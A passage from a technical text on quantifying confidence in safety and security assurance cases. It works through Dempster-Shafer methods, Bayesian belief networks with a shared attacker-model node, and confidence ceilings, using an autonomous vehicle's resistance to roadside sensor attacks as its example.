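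### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The strongest criticism of numerical confidence predates Assurance 2.0. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposed methods and found that, for nine of them, variants of worked examples led to implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method avoids these problems.

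A combined confidence score can hide one weak subclaim among many. Graydon and Holloway applied a method by Ayoub and others to a system with 21 hazards, and the score for how well the evidence supports safety was 0.801. They then supposed that engineers had entered the wrong premises into the proof for one hazard, so that the proof showed nothing. The score fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still acceptable under the method. It was also acceptable when operating history showed that one hazard was occurring far more often than allowed.

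Bloomfield and Rushby admit that most of their own rules are also insensitive to one weak subclaim among twenty. They argue that an assessor judges the subclaims before anyone calculates confidence, and would not have judged such a weak one true. Its parent claim would therefore be false or unsupported, and the developer would have to correct the case before anyone calculated a number. This is a good answer when the assessor knows about the weakness.

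Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example in which a parent claim has two subclaims with confidence 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the developer replaces the stronger subclaim with ten smaller ones, all at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call the example contrived. They argue that assessors should divide a claim where it divides naturally, and that if a developer splits one test campaign into ten, each part will justify less confidence than the whole.

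That reply is about dividing the evidence, but Graydon and Holloway's objection is about dividing the claim. A narrower claim is at least as likely to be true as the broad claim that contains it, so confidence in the parts need not fall. If the ten parts also share the weight of the subclaim they replaced, the average stays at 72.5%. But 72.5% is still too high when both original subclaims have to be true, because confidence in the parent claim then cannot exceed 50%.

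Graydon and Holloway's figures for this effect need a correction. They reported that merging nineteen of the 21 hazards into one, which left three, lowered the score from 0.765 to 0.079. The average of the three remaining scores is actually 0.555; the 0.079 comes from dividing their sum by 21 instead of 3. The result still depends on how the analyst divides the hazards, but much less than they reported.

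Zhao and others used a method to calculate confidence that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated its hazards. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway changed the 85% to 99.9% and then to 0.1%, and the result moved only to 90.0% and 86.4%. Someone with almost no confidence that the list is complete should not be 86% confident that eliminating the hazards on it made the system safe.

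Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the hazard list as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in it by confidence in the subclaims. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, they get 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. At 0.1% the product would be almost zero, but they would already have rejected the argument as unsound. The result rises and falls with confidence in the list, as it should. But the near-zero figure, like the 0.80 above, is hard to accept as a probability of safety, because a bad hazard list is a reason to distrust the argument but does not show that the system is dangerous.

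Graydon and Holloway also criticised rules that multiply confidence values. In one of their examples, the assessor is certain or has very high confidence about seventeen of twenty hazards and high confidence about the other three, yet the method yields very low confidence in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby cite such results as a reason for withdrawing their product rule. But such a result can be reasonable. If twenty independent conditions must all hold and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them hold is 0.36. Barrett and colleagues likewise warn that small doubts can add up to a significant one in a large argument.

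Graydon and Holloway also object that hardly anyone had tested whether these methods give trustworthy results. They found two empirical studies. One calibrated and evaluated a method on the judgments of 31 students, apparently using the same data for both. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples but offer no experiment. Practitioners also seem doubtful. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom expressed a positive opinion of quantitative methods.

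Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for any such method. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments for one system should give similar results, and systems with higher confidence should have fewer accidents. The vehicle's developer could run the first test by giving the four reports to several assessors who do not consult one another. If one assessor uses the maximum and another the product of doubts, the test will reveal the disagreement.

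### Dempster-Shafer theory

Half of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway examined use Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative. Ordinary probability divides all confidence between a claim and its negation, but Dempster-Shafer theory lets the assessor assign some to neither. For example, an assessor looking at a blurred image of a traffic light could assign 0.6 to "red", 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.1 to "any colour". The belief in red is 0.6. The plausibility of red is one minus the belief that the light is some other colour, which is 0 here, so the plausibility is 1.

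This separates ignorance from conflicting evidence, both of which might appear as 0.5 in ordinary probability. The dispute is mainly about how to combine sources. Dempster's original rule multiplies the assignments, discards contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. It assumes that the sources are independent. Graydon and Holloway report that Ayoub and others acknowledged that safety arguments often violate this assumption.

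In the stopped car example, suppose each of the four items assigns 0.826 to the top claim and leaves 0.174 unassigned. Under Dempster's rule, the combined unassigned part is 0.174⁴, so belief in the claim is 0.999. The product of doubts gives the same figure, because both methods treat the four items as independent. Recording ignorance separately for each item does not help if none of the four covers a particular attack.

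Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. They also object that these methods use one calculation to assess logical soundness, counter-evidence and strength. Strong evidence for one requirement can then hide missing evidence for another. Using a method by Zeng and others, Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in one of four safety requirements from very high to very low. The share of belief assigned to "very high confidence" in the system's safety fell only from 0.988 to 0.973.

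*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, a related approach that rates belief, disbelief and uncertainty, to propagate confidence through a whole argument. An assessor using it for the vehicle would still have to justify any assumption that the four items are independent.

### A false subclaim that everyone believes

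Bloomfield and Rushby's solution for one weak subclaim depends on somebody noticing the weakness. A shared blind spot is harder to deal with because everyone is confident. Suppose again that the developer's threat analysis left out attacks on several sensors at once. The argument has a sideclaim that the listed attacks are all that a roadside attacker can carry out, and nobody knows that it is false.

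The diagram passes the validity check because all its parts are connected and every branch ends in evidence. The measured claims are also true, since the penetration testers had no open finding and the vehicle passed all 3,000 scenarios. The assessor then turns to the sideclaim. For a similar sideclaim about a list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The developer's engineers can produce such evidence for their threat analysis because they worked carefully, even though they missed the attack. The same engineers then list nine doubts, and the evidence removes all nine.

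The argument is unsound because one of its premises is false, but the assessor judges it sound and uses the product of doubts to calculate a confidence of 0.999. The calculation does not reveal the mistake because every figure entered into it is favourable. Checking soundness first prevents a high number from outweighing a doubt that somebody has raised, but the number is unreliable if the assessor wrongly judged the argument sound.

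The check could still have caught this omission. Bloomfield and Rushby require a sideclaim about hazards to cover them in combination as well as individually. An assessor who applied this requirement to attacks would search the combinations of sensors, as in eliminative argumentation, and leave the top claim unsupported. The search would again miss any form of interference that nobody had listed, such as ordinary mirrors before researchers tried them against lidar.

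The sideclaim of independence has the same limitation, because people who share a blind spot are likely to overestimate how independent their evidence is. The 0.8 in the example may therefore be too high. A single figure also doesn't show which shared assumption worries the assessor or which items it affects. For subclaims with such complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, drawn by hand for each case.

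## Modelling shared causes in a Bayesian belief network

In a Bayesian belief network (BBN), an assessor names what might connect the four items of evidence, gives that connection a probability and calculates its effect. A single figure, such as 80% confidence that the items are independent, does not show what might connect them or which of them would fail together. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1997) applied a BBN to nuclear plants in *Bayesian belief network model for the safety assessment of nuclear computer-based systems*.

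### Nodes, arrows and tables

A BBN consists of a graph and a set of probability tables. Each node is an uncertain variable, such as whether the top claim is true or whether the vehicle passed the test suite. A variable can also be numeric, and Queen Mary University of London's *What is a Bayesian network?* gives the number of faults found in testing as an example. An arrow from one node to another means that the first, called the parent, influences the second. The arrows must not form a loop. A node's table gives the probability of each state for every combination of its parents' states, and a node without parents has only a prior probability for each state.

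The simplest network for the stopped car has five nodes. Arrows run from the top claim to each of the four items, because whether the vehicle resists attack affects the results. The claim has a prior of 0.5, and each item's table contains the probabilities 0.95 and 0.20 from the example.

The missing arrows are assumptions too. This network has no arrow between the penetration test and the test suite, so it treats them as conditionally independent given the claim. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, define this to mean that someone who already knows whether the claim is true learns nothing about one result from the other. In a BBN, every node is independent, given its parents, of all nodes that it does not influence directly or indirectly. The probability of any complete combination of states is therefore a product with one table entry per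 node:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This reduces the number of probabilities the assessor has to estimate. A full table for six yes-or-no variables needs 63, while the six-node network built below for the vehicle needs 18.

### Building a network

An assessor can build a network in five steps, often returning to an earlier step after a later one exposes a mistake.

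1. Choose the variables. These include the top claim, the results that the assessor can observe, and anything unobserved that might affect several results at once.
2. Draw the dependencies. For every pair of nodes without an arrow between them, ask whether learning the state of one would change an opinion about the other when the parents' states are already known.
3. Elicit the tables, by asking experts for each probability or estimating it from data.
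4. Enter the evidence by fixing each observed node to the state that occurred. Software then uses Bayes' rule to update all the other nodes, including the parents of the observed ones.
5. Vary the inputs to see which of them the result depends on.

The second step is the hardest because the graph may omit a dependency that nobody thought of. A yes-or-no claim can also be too coarse to make the items independent. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes a network in which two kinds of evidence are independent for someone who knows the system's exact failure probability and whether its specification is correct, but not for someone who knows only that the failure probability is above 0.001. Similarly, the top claim does not separate vehicles with obvious weaknesses from those with obscure ones.

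### Two kinds of evidence and one specification

Littlewood and Wright studied an argument with two legs, or separate lines of support, for the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. In the first leg, engineers test the system and see no failures. In the second, they verify by logical reasoning that the system meets its specification. Both legs depend on the specification, even though they look very different.

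| Node | Parents |
|---|---|
| Is the specification correct? | None |
| The system's true failure probability | Specification |
| Is the test oracle correct? | Specification |
| Result of the verification | Specification, failure probability |
| Result of the tests | Test oracle, failure probability |
| Is the claim accepted? | Both results |

If the specification is wrong, engineers may prove that the system meets it even though the system behaves incorrectly. They may also derive an oracle from the specification that accepts wrong outputs. Littlewood and Wright made the worst-case assumptions that a system always passes verification against an incorrect specification and that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure.

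One of their calculations isolates the effect of this connection. They assume that the specification is correct with probability 0.8, that verification against a correct specification makes no mistakes, and that the system passes 4,602 tests. With the same evidence, the remaining doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is correct whenever the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is wrong.

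Littlewood and Wright also give a "reasonably plausible example" in which the second leg reduces doubt to about a third. Each leg alone leaves a doubt of about 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045, whereas multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014.

However, the gain depends on an odd assumption. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and of the oracle as positively associated in this example, but the probabilities they print have a negative association. The oracle is correct in 71% of cases with a wrong specification and in only 38% of cases with a correct one. If the association is reversed and everything else stays the same, their formula gives a combined doubt of about 0.09, so the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt that verification leaves. In another of their examples, the association is positive and the specification and oracle each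 have an 80% chance of being correct. Testing alone then leaves a doubt of 0.074, and adding verification reduces it only to 0.062.

### Favourable results that lower confidence

Adding a second leg can even reduce the confidence that the evidence justifies. Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for such cases and found one in which each leg raises confidence on its own, but both together justify less confidence than the tests alone.

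| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful verification | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

Adding the successful verification to the tests multiplies the doubt by almost 90. Beforehand, the expert in this example was almost certain that the specification was correct but gave the system less than a 1% chance of being perfect. An imperfect system would nearly always fail verification against a correct specification, but any system would pass against a wrong one. A pass is therefore surprising, and a wrong specification would explain it, so the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.04% after the tests alone to 3.7% after both results. A wrong specification also makes a wrong oracle likely, which makes the tests weaker evidence.

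Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that real experts may not hold such beliefs, and that their cautious assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They present the effect as possible and do not estimate how often it occurs. They had not expected it when they built the network, and they concluded that people should not naively trust the numbers BBN software produces. Their network had only six nodes, so they could trace the cause by algebra. In a large network, an assessor might see only an unexplained drop in confidence, or fail to notice that a result rests on an implausible table.

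### Checking the specification before testing

Bloomfield and Rushby's software example, in which incorrect software passes its tests 33.07% of the time, comes from a similar network. In that network, the specification is correct with probability 0.99. The software is correct with probability 0.99 if the specification is correct and 0.50 if the specification is wrong. Testers derive the oracle from the specification, so a wrong specification nearly always produces a wrong oracle.

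Nobody observes the oracle directly, and its quality is hard to assess. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a node for whether the specification looks testable, which someone can judge before testing begins. A correct specification gets a high rating with probability 0.95 and an incorrect one with probability 0.20. These are the probabilities that the oracle is correct:

| Specification | High testability rating | Low testability rating |
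|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Incorrect | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Testing only after a high rating reduces wrongful acceptance from 33.07% to 13.33%. Correct software also passes slightly more often, at 99.45% instead of 98.53%. The check helps because it gives information about the shared cause that more tests with the same oracle would not.

The published tables do not reproduce the two percentages for incorrect software. The test-results table gives incorrect software a 0.30 probability of passing if the oracle is wrong, but the percentages require about 0.86. With 0.30, wrongful acceptance without the check would be about 14%, less than half the published figure, and the check would reduce it to 8%, which is still worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they "plucked" their numbers "from the air" and care more about the relationships among them, so the discrepancy does little harm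 to their argument. In a real assessment it could change a decision, so a reviewer should recalculate at least a few results by hand.

### The attacker model as a shared parent

In the stopped-car example, the attacker model plays a similar role to the specification. If the attacks that all four groups considered include the ones possible at the roadside, each item of evidence can expose a vulnerable vehicle. Otherwise, as with the incomplete threat analysis, all four groups may do their work well but consider the wrong attacks.

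The assessor therefore adds a sixth node, "the common attacker model covers the attacks really available", with an arrow to each of the four items. The node has a 0.8 probability of being true. If it is true, each item's table is unchanged. If it is false, each item comes out favourable with probability 0.95, whether or not the top claim is true.

| Attacker model adequate? | Top claim true? | Penetration test clean | Same for the other three items |
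|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 each |
| Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.20 each |
| No | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 each |
| No | No | 0.95 | 0.95 each |

Without the new node, the calculation multiplies four independent results. A resistant vehicle gets all four favourable results with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.8145, and a vulnerable one with probability 0.20⁴ = 0.0016. Since the prior is 0.5, confidence in the claim is

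0.8145 / (0.8145 + 0.0016) = 0.998

With the new node, the probability for a resistant vehicle is still 0.8145. For a vulnerable vehicle, it is now an average over the two states of the attacker model:

0.8 × 0.0016 + 0.2 × 0.8145 = 0.1642

Confidence is then

0.8145 / (0.8145 + 0.1642) = 0.832

Doubt has risen from 0.002 to 0.168. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the attacker model is inadequate, where a vulnerable vehicle is as likely as a resistant one to get favourable results. Confidence is now 0.832, close to the 0.826 that the original table gave for a single item, but this is partly a coincidence. In the new network, a vulnerable vehicle gets a favourable result with probability 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.35, so a single favourable item raises confidence only to 0.731.

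The new node thus weakens each item of evidence and also makes the items dependent on each other. Four independent items, each with an error rate of 0.35, would still give a confidence of 0.982, so most of the lost confidence comes from the dependence. Among vulnerable vehicles, a clean penetration test raises the probability of a clean test suite from 0.35 to 0.61.

The network also updates the shared parent. After four favourable results, the probability that the attacker model is adequate falls from 0.80 to 0.67. An inadequate model makes good results likely for any vehicle, so a run of them is a reason to suspect the model. The assessor should therefore become more confident in the vehicle and less confident in the threat analysis.

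### Varying the tables

All the numbers in this network are invented, so the assessor should find out which ones matter. Each row below changes one part of the network and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Change | Confidence after four favourable results |
|---|---|
| None | 0.832 |
| Attacker model adequate with probability 0.95 | 0.951 |
| Attacker model adequate with probability 0.50 | 0.666 |
| Error rate 0.05 instead of 0.20 when the model is adequate | 0.833 |
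| Error rate 0.50 instead of 0.20 when the model is adequate | 0.793 |
| Penetration test independent of the attacker model, error rate 0.20 | 0.958 |
| Inadequate model also makes the top claim less likely | 0.780 |

Improving the tests of attacks already in the model so that each item's error rate falls from 0.20 to 0.05 raises confidence by only 0.001. Removing one arrow raises it far more, but the figure of 0.958 depends on the assumption that the penetration testers detect attacks outside the common model as reliably as attacks inside it. Testers who merely have permission to try other attacks would probably achieve less.

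The last row adds an arrow from the attacker model to the top claim. Developers design defences against the attacks they expect, so a vehicle with an incomplete attacker model is more likely to be vulnerable. The claim has a prior of 0.55 if the model is adequate and 0.30 if it is not, which keeps the overall prior at 0.50. Littlewood and Wright made a similar assumption when they required systems with incorrect specifications to be less reliable on the whole. The arrow is plausible for the vehicle too, and without it the 0.832 is somewhat high.

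With one further change, the network also reproduces their result that more favourable evidence can lower confidence. Suppose that an inadequate attacker model makes every item favourable with certainty, because none of the groups examines anything that could fail. Three favourable results then give confidence of 0.754, but a fourth lowers it to 0.749. If the model is adequate, a resistant vehicle still produces an occasional bad result, perhaps because of a dirty lens. A record with no bad results is therefore slightly more typical of evaluations that cannot find anything. Littlewood and Wright prove that successful tests never lower confidence in a claim that a system never fails, but their proof relies on perfect systems passing every test, whereas resistant vehicles in this network sometimes get unfavourable results.

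Changing the network's structure can affect confidence less than changing one of its probabilities. Suppose half of the vulnerable vehicles have obvious weaknesses that each item of evidence misses with probability 0.02, and half have obscure ones that each item misses with probability 0.38. The average is still 0.20. This lowers confidence from 0.998 to 0.987 in the network without a shared parent, but only from 0.832 to 0.826 in the network with one. An assessor with limited time should therefore work on the probability that the attacker model is adequate before refining the kinds of weakness.

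### Where the probabilities come from

That probability is also one of the hardest to estimate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach even in an argument's lowest-level claims, particularly when they involve judgments about uncertain future outcomes. The claim that a threat analysis includes every attack someone will carry out during the vehicle's life involves such a judgment. An assessor could start by counting how many older threat analyses of similar vehicles omitted an attack that researchers later demonstrated. The count would be a rough guide, since some successful attacks may still be unknown.

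Another problem is estimating the probabilities for false conditions. An item with two yes-or-no parents needs four entries in its probability table, and one with ten needs 1,024. Many entries describe situations that experts have never seen. Nešić and colleagues consider it difficult at best, and typically impossible, to estimate reliably how likely a conclusion is when some of its premises are false. They therefore calculate a lower limit for confidence, using only cases in which the premises are true. The vehicle's assessor cannot leave out the other cases, because the row for a vulnerable vehicle and an inadequate attacker model contributes nearly all of the doubt.

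Calculation may also make experts' estimates look more exact than they are. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) give the example of software turning several estimates like "about 80%" into 73.3662625%, when "about 75%" would be more honest. They treat elicited values as starting points and examine the proportional change in the result as those values vary. The 0.832 should be treated similarly. Reporting only this figure would overstate what the assessor knows. If the report gives a range from 0.67 to 0.95 and explains the reason for it, the developer can see which estimate to improve.

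### Networks generated from an argument diagram

Drawing a network by hand takes judgment, and several researchers have tried to generate one from the argument instead. Bloomfield and Rushby examine a method by Denney, Pai and Habli that turns each claim into a node and draws an arrow from it to the claim it supports, so the network has the same shape as the argument diagram. In the stopped-car example, arrows would run from the four items to the top claim, the reverse of their direction in the network above.

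The four items would then have no parents. In a BBN, nodes without parents are independent of each other until someone enters evidence about something they both influence, so the generator builds in independence before anyone supplies a number. It can't do better because an argument diagram records what supports what, but not that four groups of engineers read the same document.

The same assumption appears in a common formula for combining several supports, called Noisy-OR. Hobbs and colleagues write it as

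confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × … × (1 − xₙvₙ)

where xᵢ is confidence in one item, vᵢ is how strongly that item supports the claim, and k, the "leakage", is confidence from sources outside the list. For example, they have 90% confidence that some test results are correct but give them a strength of only 17%, because no finite amount of testing is likely to cover the algorithm. Four items at 0.826 with full strength and no leakage give 0.999, the same as the product of doubts. More leakage would raise the result further.

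Writing the assumption into the argument helps only partly. If the assessor adds the sideclaim "the attacker model covers the attacks really available", a generator of this kind will connect it to the top claim. Doubt about the attacker model will then reduce confidence in that claim, but the network still will not represent the attacker model as a shared cause of the four favourable results. The probability that the attacker model is adequate would therefore stay at 0.80 after the evidence, when it should fall to 0.67.

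Hobbs and colleagues suggest a way to find some of the missing connections. They were prompted by a team that discovered, after issuing a safety case, that one piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on results in many branches of the argument. They now attach information to each piece of evidence, such as who produced it, who approved it and which equipment they used. A program then looks for people or tools shared by many pieces of evidence and recalculates confidence with that evidence in doubt.

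Hobbs and colleagues tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The program flagged a reviewer who had approved a 29-page report in less than three hours. She had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. Entering the information by hand was tedious, so they recommend taking it from existing document systems.

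The obvious extra entry for the vehicle's developer is the threat analysis from which each group took its list of attacks. The program would then trace all four items to one document, and the assessor could add the shared parent. The program would still miss connections that nobody records, such as a lack of radar expertise in every team.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest developing a justified theory for a particular combination of evidence as an alternative to building a network by hand. If researchers knew which kinds of attack a given test suite misses and which of those a given penetration test would find, an assessor could use that knowledge directly. No such theory seems to exist yet for attacks on vehicle perception.

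### Estimated effort

Diemert and Weber estimated how long three quantitative methods would take on a case of about 350 nodes. The BBN method, by Hobbs and Lloyd, follows the structure of the argument and uses formulas such as Noisy-OR. The second method uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which leaves part of the assessor's belief unassigned. In the third, Diemert and Weber's own Certus, assessors describe belief in words, from "reject" to "certain", and write rules for combining them. A rule might set belief in the top claim to the lowest of the beliefs in its supports.

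| Method | Decisions, average case | Estimated hours, average case | Decisions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| BBN | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

These hours come from a model, not from timing assessors. Diemert and Weber relied on intuition to assume five minutes for each judgment about a piece of evidence and half a minute for each decision about combining beliefs. For the average case, they also assumed that software supplies sensible defaults for four out of five steps.

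Most of the estimated time comes from the assumption that each judgment about a piece of evidence takes five minutes. The modelled case has 132 pieces of evidence, so these judgments take 11 of the 13 or 14 hours estimated for Certus and the BBN method. The Dempster-Shafer method requires two judgments per piece, which take 22 of its 26 hours. If the second judgment took only a minute, that method would need about 17 hours. The one-hour difference between Certus and the BBN method is too small to guide a choice.

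The model also treats the argument as a simple tree, so it omits the most important work for the stopped car, looking for shared causes and adding arrows for them. The vehicle's network has six nodes and 18 table entries, and the calculation takes minutes, but finding out whether the four groups used the same threat analysis, and how complete it was, could take weeks.

### What practitioners think

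Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, nine of them in the automotive industry. All 19 had used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, and twelve had used defeaters. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods and one a positive opinion.

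Some doubted that the methods work at all and warned that stakeholders might trust a figure merely because it is a number. One objection was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others expected difficulty justifying a particular value to a regulator, or doubted that experts could express their knowledge as probabilities. One asked whom to believe if two people enter completely different numbers.

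The interviews also covered reasons for not using any confidence assessment method. Thirteen people mentioned the extra work, twelve mentioned a lack of guidance, and ten found the results hard to interpret. For example, they did not know whether a result of 0.82 was enough to deploy a system, or whether raising it to 0.87 would make a difference.

The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentages may not represent the industry. Eleven of the thirteen with a negative opinion knew of quantitative methods but had not used them on a real system. Only two participants had, which is too little experience to show whether the methods are useful in practice. One of them was positive, and the other's opinion was unclear. The positive one found that experts gave more useful assessments when they could react to a provisional figure, even an arbitrary one, than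 when they had to produce one from nothing. An assessor could likewise show the four groups the 0.8 for the attacker model and ask each what would make it too high.

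## Whether the combined figure is sound against an adaptive attacker

The 0.8 for the attacker model deserves this scrutiny because it limits how high confidence can go. Four favourable results raise the network's output to 0.832, and more results of the same kind could never raise it to 0.834. Only a different kind of evidence can raise that limit. The assessor can't say by how much without assigning a probability to what an intelligent opponent might find, and there are serious objections to doing so.

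### The ceiling

With a prior of 0.5, 500 of every 1,000 vehicles like the one in the example resist every roadside attack and 500 do not. If 100 of the vulnerable ones can be defeated only by attacks in the shared blind spot, such as attacks on several sensors at once, perfect tests of all other attacks would expose the other 400. That would leave 500 resistant vehicles and 100 vulnerable ones with identical records. Confidence in any one of them would be 500/600, or 0.833, and more tests of the same kind could not raise it.

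In general, let b be the probability, if the claim is false, that the failure lies only in the shared blind spot. Let p be the probability that a resistant vehicle gets favourable results on every item, and r the same probability for a vulnerable vehicle with a weakness outside the blind spot. Vehicles with weaknesses only in the blind spot look like resistant ones, so they also get favourable results with probability p. The joint likelihood ratio is then

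p / (b × p + (1 − b) × r) ≤ p / (b × p) = 1/b

because r cannot be negative. Adding items makes r smaller but leaves b unchanged. The odds of the claim can therefore never exceed the prior odds divided by b. With a prior of 0.5, the ceiling on confidence is 1/(1 + b).

| Favourable items | b = 0 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.826 | 0.800 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.944 | 0.828 |
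| 4 | 0.998 | 0.951 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 0.952 | 0.833 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 0.952 | 0.833 |

A higher prior raises the maximum confidence an assessor can reach without raising the limit on how much the evidence can contribute. When b is 0.2, the evidence multiplies the odds by at most five, so an assessor who starts at 0.9 can reach at most 0.978.

The two-legged argument of Littlewood and Wright has a similar limit. In their extreme case, where a wrong specification always brings a wrong test oracle, their formula gives the doubt of 0.098 even with no tests. Verification in that case never passes a faulty system if the specification is correct, so any faulty system that passes has a wrong specification and therefore an oracle that cannot detect its failures. In less extreme cases, their plots show doubt approaching a limit above zero as the number of tests grows.

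### What the ceiling assumes

The derivation does not assume that the items are independent, because p and r are joint probabilities for the whole set of results. It does rely on three other conditions.

First, b counts only vehicles whose weaknesses all lie in the blind spot. It excludes a vehicle vulnerable to both a known printed pattern and an attack on two sensors, because the test suite might expose the weakness to the pattern.

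Second, b is a probability given that the claim is false. In the basic network it equals the 0.2 probability that the attacker model is inadequate, because that network treats the model's adequacy and the claim as independent. In the variant where an inadequate model also makes the claim less likely, the model is inadequate for 28% of the vulnerable vehicles, so b is 0.28 and the ceiling is 0.781. This explains why that variant gave only 0.780.

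Third, vehicles with weaknesses only in the blind spot must pass each item exactly as often as resistant ones. If those with weaknesses passed with probability 0.90 instead of 0.95, the evidence would distinguish the two groups slightly, and confidence would be 0.860 after four items and 0.896 after ten. Confidence could then exceed the limit, but only after many items.

The opposite case is worse. Software that discards every unusual reading might raise fewer false alarms than a resistant vehicle's software, yet be easier to deceive with something that looks normal. If such vehicles always got favourable results, further favourable items would eventually lower confidence, as in one variant of the network. Here confidence would peak at 0.806 after three items and fall to 0.750 after ten. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show more generally in *Too good to be true* that unanimous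 support can lower confidence when a systemic failure may have affected how the observations were produced.

### Two candidates for a fifth item

Suppose the developer can pay for either a second test suite or an evaluation by a team free to try attacks outside the attacker model. The second suite would be built from the same threat analysis as the first and have the same error rates. The team's evaluation seems weaker, because it gives a favourable result for 40% of vulnerable vehicles, while the suite does so for only 20% of vehicles with weaknesses it covers.

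| Fifth item, with a favourable result | Passes vehicles with other weaknesses | Passes vehicles vulnerable only in the blind spot | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second suite from the same threat analysis | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.833 |
| Perfect test of every attack in the attacker model | 0 | 0.95 | 0.833 |
| Team free to leave the attacker model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.922 |
| Team free on paper that tries only familiar attacks | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.833 |

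After four favourable results, more than 99% of the remaining doubt concerns the blind spot, so the error rate there decides what a fifth item is worth. The last two rows have the same average error rate over all vulnerable vehicles, 0.40, but the team that tries only familiar attacks adds almost nothing. The assessor therefore has to find out whether the team could really have found an attack outside the model. Several conditions matter:

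- The team writes its own list of attacks before seeing the developer's threat analysis.
- The contract allows every attack within the limits of the top claim, including attacks on several sensors and methods that nobody has published.
- The team has the expertise, equipment and time for such attacks.
- The team judges success by whether the vehicle brakes, without relying on its alarms.
- The developer commits to disclosing the result in advance.

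The last condition prevents a developer from hiring several teams and showing only the best report. If three independent teams each miss a vulnerable vehicle with probability 0.40, there is a 0.78 probability that at least one returns a clean report. An assessor who sees only a clean report chosen this way should have 0.864 confidence that the vehicle resists attack, instead of 0.922.

The 0.40 also needs support. A developer could have engineers plant weaknesses outside the attacker model in ten test vehicles or simulations, then see how many the team finds. If the team misses four, the estimate is 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.74. That range corresponds to a final confidence between 0.86 and 0.97. The trial would also favour the team somewhat, because it would include only weaknesses that someone had already thought of.

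A clean report from a second free team raises confidence from 0.922 to 0.966 if the two teams miss attacks independently. If they always miss the same attacks, confidence stays at 0.922.

### Whether anyone can estimate b

Any value for b is a guess, because b describes attacks nobody has thought of. But leaving b out of the calculation amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is the least plausible value for four items built from one threat analysis.

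The assessor can also work backwards from the confidence that a decision requires. With a prior of 0.5, confidence can reach 0.95 only if b is at most 0.053, and 0.99 only if b is at most 0.010. To claim 0.99, the developer would have to argue that no more than one in a hundred vulnerable vehicles has weaknesses only in the blind spot. Past omissions from threat analyses and the record of published defences would make that hard to defend, although they don't give an exact value for b.

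An assessor who is unsure about b needs only its average, because b enters the likelihood ratio through a weighted sum. If the assessor gives b an 80% chance of being 0.05 and a 20% chance of being 0.80, the average is 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.833. Using only the most likely value of b would give a ceiling of 0.952, so a small chance of a very large blind spot can dominate the result.

These replies can show that a figure as high as 0.99 is unjustified, but they can't establish any particular figure, such as 0.832 rather than 0.75.

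### Attackers choose their attacks

Probability can describe uncertainty about a fixed fact as well as random events. It can therefore be used even though an attacker deliberately picks whatever works, which is another objection to the figure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the scenarios behind a confidence figure as "a space of possibilities, not a population from which we sample". Whether some roadside attack would hide the stopped car from this particular vehicle depends on the vehicle and the available equipment, not on which attack the attacker picks. The assessor doesn't know whether one would, and 0.832 expresses how strongly the evidence supports one answer.

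This reply works because the top claim says "cannot". For a claim about how often attacks succeed, the attacker's choice matters a great deal. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses a model by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo to connect confidence with future failures. If c is the confidence that a system has no faults, and f is the probability that a faulty system fails on any one demand, the probability of surviving n demands is

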